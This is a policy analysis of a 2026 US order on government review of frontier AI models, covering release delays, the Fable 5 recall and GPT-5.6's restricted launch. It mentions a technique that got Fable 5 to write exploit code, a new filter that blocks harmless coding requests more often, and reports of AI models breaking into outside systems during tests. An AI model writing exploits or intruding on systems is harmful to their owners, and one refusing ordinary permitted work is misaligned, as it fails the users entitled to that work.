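Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The process also sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model exceeds it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

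In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government protected access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

Developers cannot tell before training whether a test of finished models will cover them, which is also true of the performance threshold that ITIF proposed in 2024. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, objected that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post that collects reactions to the order, includes his comments.

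The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to other trusted partners, such as the companies in Project Glasswing. Many reports, including those by WIRED, O'Brien (2026) in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, and the Atlantic Council in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, wrongly described the 30 days as the time before public release. The public usually gets a model later than these partners, so the wait for the open market can exceed 30 days, as the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues pointed out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

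Suppose a developer finishes a covered model on 1 September and gives the government the full 30 days. Partners get the model on 1 October and use it for a month to repair their software, and the public gets it at the start of November. If the developer had planned the month with partners anyway, the order delays public release by 30 days. If the developer would otherwise have released the model straight to the public, the delay is about 60 days. If officials could start with a nearly finished copy in August, while the developer was still completing its own checks, the order might add no delay.

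Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, noted that the order also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered. The order does not limit how long officials can take to choose partners either. A company could lose more time to those decisions than to the 30 days.

Under the last clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Hayes and colleagues found no penalty for a developer that opts out and no power to delay a release. The clause prevents officials from citing Section 3 as authority for a licence, but it does not restrict their powers under other laws, and a later president could replace the order. Sacks therefore overstated the clause when he described it as expressly forbidding a licensing regime. The administration soon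 used one of its powers under other laws, export controls, against Anthropic's models.

### The argument over delay

Sacks had warned Trump that voluntary review would become a licence in practice, slow releases and give China an advantage, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Some people who disagreed with Sacks about regulation also feared a disguised licence. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* supports the order on balance but calls the framework effectively mandatory, because a frontier company that refused the president would suffer for it. The federal government is also a large customer. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the NSA director could use the discretion over covered models against companies in conflict with the government, such as Anthropic.

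This fear is based on how officials might behave rather than on the order's text. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic made the fear credible, but a government prepared to act that way does not need a 30-day framework, and the US government had already restricted Mythos without one.

The argument about China came closest to a calculation. In the week after the signing, Sacks said on television that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. The table compares the three proposed windows with that lead. It also applies them to the invented company from the first section, using the same assumptions about customers and rivals.

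| Window | Share of a six-to-nine-month lead | Loss if customers are patient | Loss if a rival launches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5–8% | $9 million | $125 million |
| 30 days | 11–17% | $20 million | $130 million |
| 90 days | 33–50% | $60 million | $150 million |

The percentages overstate the danger to the American lead. A laboratory can train its next model while officials examine the finished one, so a later release does not necessarily slow research. If every release slips by 30 days, the lead in released models shrinks by 30 days in total, even after many releases. Chinese developers also have to wait for their own regulator.

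Lost revenue could still slow research indirectly. Ball argued later in June that developers recover much of the cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so every week of delay cuts into that period (quoted in Willison 2026). Ninety days is longer than a product cycle, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. A model delayed the full 90 days might therefore be out of date at launch unless its successor was delayed too.

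When a company faces a rival, the length of the review window matters much less than whether the rival also takes part. Extending the window from 14 days to 90 adds only $25 million to the company's loss, because most of the loss comes from letting the rival launch first. The calculation assumes that the rival wins the same share of customers however long the delay, though a longer delay would probably help it win more. Even so, a voluntary scheme leaves this loss with the companies that cooperate, so the industry's preference for a voluntary framework conflicts with its fear of losing ground to competitors.

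In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, written after Trump had rejected the draft, the law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued for accepting the delay. They called a 90-day window "a real cost in a fast-moving race", because a company that takes part ships later than one that does not. They also conceded that officials could use the choice of partners to favour some companies, and that a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one. They thought the cyberattacks that frontier models make possible justified accepting these drawbacks.

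Their judgement depends heavily on what they thought would happen without an order. They expected the government to keep getting access through back channels, on terms that varied by case. Large companies might also delay using a new model if they were unsure it was safe. After a serious attack, a White House under pressure would probably impose something harsher than the draft. Ball agreed that the informal system was bad but still thought the order was a mistake. He asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer.

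One answer is that the window is meant to protect other people's software, whatever happens to the model. It gives defenders time to use the new model to find flaws before criminals have it. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren doubted how much this would achieve. He wrote that finding flaws is often the easy part, and that many school districts and water utilities fail to install the repairs they already have. Hayes and colleagues noted that if a new model fixes a security problem in the old one, a delay leaves customers with the problem for another month.

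### Where 90, 30 and 14 came from

Nobody appears to have published an estimate supporting any of the three numbers. The draft and the signed order give no reason for theirs, and reports of the industry's request for 14 days mention no calculation of lost sales or testing time. According to WIRED, Trump thought enough companies would support 30 days. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, wrote in *A Buffer Is Not a Cure* that a reporter had asked him whether 90 days was right and that he had no "clean number" to offer. He thought too much software was exposed for any window to make it safe.

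Sacks called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because it let laboratories take part "without delaying new model releases", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). The review would cause no delay if it ran alongside the developer's own final checks and those checks took at least 30 days. Sacks does not appear to have said how long they take. If he was right, the order caused almost no delay, and much of the industry's objection to it had disappeared.

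There was some evidence for an estimate. Under the targets AISI had published in 2024, 14 days would allow a standard test, and 30 days might allow expert probing but probably not all of AISI's levels in turn. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued for longer windows in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien) because outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them, but it did not propose a number of days.

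The length of the review window also affects how many models the government would have to review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein reported Chilson's observation that companies had recently released six models in three months. If the order covered every model released at that rate, the government would have six under review at once with a 90-day window, two with a 30-day window, and about one with a 14-day window. Sacks expected the order to apply only to large advances in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not to routine updates. That limit would reduce the number under review, but the order's text does not include it.

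Negotiating a single pre-release period may also have been a mistake. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) argued that the period need not be the same for every model or agency, and that some defenders could manage with access close to the release date. A minor update might then wait a few days and a model like Mythos much longer. However, developers could not plan a launch until officials had classified the model.

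### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies implemented the order. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing the results within the government, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

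Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish again where possible. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) praised the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and its findings of security flaws in DeepSeek's models. These reports had helped businesses decide which models to avoid, so the halt also withheld evidence that served the administration's own aim of promoting American AI.

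Secrecy extended beyond the reports to the benchmark, which was classified from the start, and to the finished framework, which the White House decided in August not to publish, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies outside the process could not read the terms on which their competitors were cooperating.

Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them, and a detailed account of what a model can attack would help attackers. Neither reason requires hiding the results. Samuel Hammond, Ball's colleague, observed that laboratories routinely publish how much their models help with biological and cyber tasks without revealing the tests. He suggested that the NSA keep its questions private but let any developer run a model against them, and that CAISI publish reports with confidential annexes.

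Without published results, outsiders cannot tell what the government found during a review or whether the developer fixed it. Those findings and fixes are the main evidence that a review window is worth the delay. The delay is equally hard to measure, because a researcher would need to know when officials got access, how long the NSA took to decide, and when the company had meant to launch. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek would not have supplied that information, but regular reports on American models could have included it.

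Companies' documents fill only part of the gap. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and its sister model Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. Companies choose what to include, so CAISI may have found weaknesses that they did not report. Even so, the public could learn more about American models from Britain's AISI than from CAISI, its US counterpart.

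In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and judge models against it. It proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. It acknowledged that an extra assessor would take time and money, but called this manageable because the centres already had secure facilities and staff with security clearances. It did not estimate how many days the check would take.

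## Releases held back by the US government, June to December 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed an order describing pre-release review as voluntary, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw a model already on sale. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI released its next model only to customers that officials had approved. These two cases provide dates, some sales figures and a partial record of what changed while the models were held back, whereas earlier arguments about delay relied on predictions.

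### The directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

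At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring foreign nationals from both models, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users from the two models and kept its other models on sale.

The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely authority. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often done this with chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but never so broadly as to cover every foreign national in the world.

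The government acted after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write code demonstrating the same exploit. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers, who could still use the other models. Anthropic was defending its own product, but officials do not appear to have published any evidence against its account.

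Anthropic argued that recalling models over a single narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts.

Officials approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it.

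American officials helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but the government still restricted it three days after the launch. A developer can therefore accept the delay of a review and still lose the product, unless it and the government agree beforehand which weaknesses would justify a recall.

### More blocked requests

Fable 5 came back with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. The filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead, so the user loses less capability than with an outright refusal.

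Anthropic was already blocking many harmless requests on purpose. It sets its filters to stop anything that does not look clearly safe, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them reaches only harmless material. It had made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users had complained. Only the extra blocks since 1 July result from the directive, and Anthropic has not said how many there are. CyberScoop expected the extra blocks to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending computer systems.

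CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which makes it hard to tell how much safety the extra blocks added.

Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable models, provide staff to work alongside the testers, and supply computing power for government research. These commitments add compliance costs, but the company gave no figure for them.

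### Twenty approved customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month when two White House offices asked the company to limit its release. A source told Axios that the officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

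On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. It had sent the companies' names to the government and received feedback on them, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) described in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI had expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but it had not expected officials to have to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

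OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process keeps its best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems, and said it did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the government picking winners and losers for access to AI", as quoted in *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post on the events of June. His concern was reasonable because a company left off the first list could fall behind a competitor on it, and officials had published no criteria and offered no appeal.

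The day before the general release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official denied OpenAI had needed permission and said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Legally, OpenAI had agreed to a request. But it did so two weeks after the government forced a rival's best models off the market, and it described cooperation as the strongest path to a wider release.

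OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Before the public release, CAISI ran further tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman told CNBC (2026) that officials had found problems and that OpenAI had made "many changes" as a result, though it had defended some of the behaviour they questioned. He did not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot judge how much safer the model became in those 13 days.

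The true delay may have been shorter. Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI planned to have human testers attack the safeguards for two more weeks before the general launch. If OpenAI would have waited for those results anyway, the government's request added almost no delay. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip for automated attacks, or roughly a thousand such chips running for a month. The company presented this as part of its own safety work, so it counts toward the alignment tax but not toward the cost of the government's request.

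| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Binding directive, three days after release | Request before release |
| Start | 12 June | 26 June |
| Access in the meantime | None until 26 June, then Mythos 5 for some US organisations | About 20 approved companies at first |
| General access | 1 July (Fable 5 only) | 9 July |
| Days without general access | 19 | At most 13 |
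| Reported change to safeguards | New filter that blocks more harmless requests | "Many changes", not described |

### Lost sales

Neither company appears to have published an estimate of what the restrictions cost it. The best evidence comes from a Financial Times article. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's decision, and then rebounded. Its annualised revenue, a month's sales multiplied by twelve, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. The article gives no figure for June.

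The lost revenue can be roughly estimated from Fable 5's later share of spending. By August, the model accounted for about 11% of business spending on Anthropic's tools, according to data from 70,000 companies collected by the payments company Ramp. That share of $65 billion in annualised revenue is about $7.2 billion a year, or $370 million over 19 days. The immediate loss was probably smaller, because many customers would have used Opus 4.8 in the meantime. The estimate leaves out customers who moved to a rival and stayed there.

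OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35%, or about $10.4 billion, between the start of July and late August, to more than $40 billion. Hammond's sources attributed much of the increase to GPT-5.6. If all of the increase came from GPT-5.6, and launching the model on 26 June would have brought that increase forward by 13 days, OpenAI also lost about $370 million in sales. Both estimates are less than 1% of the company's annualised revenue.

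Other factors affected sales much more. According to Fortune's account of a securities filing in November, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, which included nearly the whole withdrawal, but by only about 47% in the third, when Fable 5 was on sale throughout. Analysts and investors told the Financial Times that price was the main reason customers had been slow to adopt Fable 5. Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model launched in late July, soon overtook it in business spending.

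Ramp's chief economist also blamed data retention rules imposed by the Trump administration. But Anthropic wrote on the day of the directive that it already required customers' data to be kept for 30 days as part of its defence against misuse, and that this had "real costs" for it. So at least part of the damage from data retention came from a safeguard Anthropic had chosen.

In October, Anthropic warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies must list such risks before they sell shares, so the warning does not show how likely Anthropic thought another directive was.

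### Did customers move to rivals?

*Quantitative Analysis* looks for customers leaving Anthropic in data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to hundreds of different models. Anthropic's share of the traffic fell from 20.7% in the week that Fable 5 came out to 17.6% in the last full week of June. The share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose to 6.7%. The post concludes that Anthropic lost customers mainly to GLM.

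The data support a weaker conclusion. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the withdrawal, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would have attracted customers anyway. The post puts GLM's share at zero in early June, but its daily figures imply nearly 2%. Total traffic on OpenRouter also grew by a third during the month. Anthropic lost the boost from Fable 5 but still handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in that last week, compared with roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before the model came out.

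OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the market. OpenAI had less than 5% of its traffic, while several Chinese companies had more than 10% each. According to the same post, the research company Forrester expected Anthropic's direct losses to be limited because large customers had had only three days to build Fable 5 into their products.

The withdrawal temporarily narrowed the American lead in models that people could use. David Sacks, who had warned in May that voluntary review would help China, described GLM-5.2 as "just a tick below Opus 4.8", the model that Anthropic's customers had to fall back on. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 so soon after the directive that it must have done most of the work beforehand, so the narrower lead is not evidence that the directive helped the company catch up technically.

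Businesses that buy AI bore some of the costs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommended that companies check for export-control risks before buying a model. Others advised customers to keep a second supplier ready. A second supplier reduces the harm if a model is suddenly withdrawn, but the customer has to test and maintain two systems.

### The framework finalised in August

On 4 August, the White House invited AI companies to review the voluntary framework that the June order called for. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic took part, along with some smaller companies. The framework is unpublished, so its contents are known only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

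According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, a covered model must be closed-source and have state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release, and an interagency group would review them for up to 30 days.

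Testing a nearly finished model gives officials more reliable results, because the developer has less opportunity to change it afterwards. But it is also more likely to delay the release, because less of the review can run alongside the developer's own final checks.

During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios did not specify whose employees, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's staff.

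If Nolan is right, this limit could set companies back more than any other part of the framework. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. A company that loses sales for 30 days can still use its new model to develop the next one, but a company whose researchers also lose access may fall behind in both sales and research. If the rule applied to each new generation of models, it could slow research as well as releases. The limit would also have a safety benefit, because an unreleased model can cause harm inside the company that built it. Nobody outside the process can tell how strict the limit is without seeing the text.

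Axios found it unclear who would count as a "trusted partner" with early access, and whether foreign governments could qualify. Britain's AISI temporarily lost access to new models seven weeks later.

### Complaints from smaller and open-weight developers

Companies that build open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit those models for review. Some told Nolan that exemption might hurt their business, because customers could come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Others thought exemption would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles.

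The second view has more support so far. Exempt developers avoid a possible 30-day delay, and the House committee chairs' November report found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models that no US agency had approved. A formal government endorsement might matter more to banks or hospitals, but there is no evidence yet that the review has become one.

The exemption for open models may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering adding these models to the framework. Because of the exemption, the framework does not cover the Chinese models that most worry Washington. Including them would be difficult, because Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer. The government also could not recall a downloaded model as it recalled Fable 5, because copies would already be on other people's computers.

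Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the framework as a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The events of June support his point about burden. Biden's order called for reports, which the Commerce Department expected to take a few hundred hours per company, and held up no releases. The Trump administration's actions kept two companies' leading models from most users for up to 19 and 13 days. But both restrictions predated the framework, and its supporters could argue that an agreed 30-day limit is better than a directive without notice or an end date.

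Secrecy weakens that defence, because a company cannot show that officials have exceeded their own rules if it has never seen those rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the government might need to classify its test of cyber abilities but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the text.

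Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan alternative that would place oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. She argued that it should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". A statute could provide the transparent process that Anthropic had asked for in June, and published rules would make launches easier to plan. Moving oversight to a civilian agency would not by itself shorten reviews.

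### Review times for later models

Altman expected the next review to go much more smoothly because both sides had learned from the first. The release dates don't show whether he was right, because each interval between releases was long enough for a full 30-day review without a visible delay. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, 75 days after GPT-5.6. By 17 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

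Companies do not appear to have published the dates needed to calculate a delay for the GPT-6 models or the later Claude models. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), but that does not show how long the review took.

Leading developers still released several new models in the second half of 2026, and no publicly acknowledged holds appear to have followed those in June.

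### Policy after the break-ins

By the time companies saw the framework, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case that week. Google confirmed another in September. The incidents made it harder to argue that safeguards only held American companies back, because those companies' own models had caused the harm.

The break-ins also exposed a gap in the framework, which provides for a review in the last 30 days before release. They happened during testing, and OpenAI's involved an unreleased model, so a review would have come too late to prevent that one. The reported limits on staff access might reduce this kind of risk, but only while officials have the model. Rules on how companies test and use models internally would address it more directly, but would also slow research.

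The companies also proposed standards of their own. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for rating the severity of techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Ratings would depend on how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first test, since weaker models could do the same work. A scale that the government accepted could therefore prevent some recalls, though companies would have an interest in setting the threshold high. By July, OpenAI had proposed a broader US-led standards body, according to CNBC's interview with Altman, who hoped that regulation would be light and would not hinder smaller companies.

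California was the first to take legal action, suing OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If such lawsuits succeed, developers will have to weigh what they would lose by delaying against the damages they might owe for releasing or testing a model too soon.

Federal policy was less steady. In September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The Washington Examiner reported that he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. This gave another security official a leading role, whereas Trahan wanted civilian control.

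In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. He had given a similar reason in May for cancelling the first signing ceremony. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.
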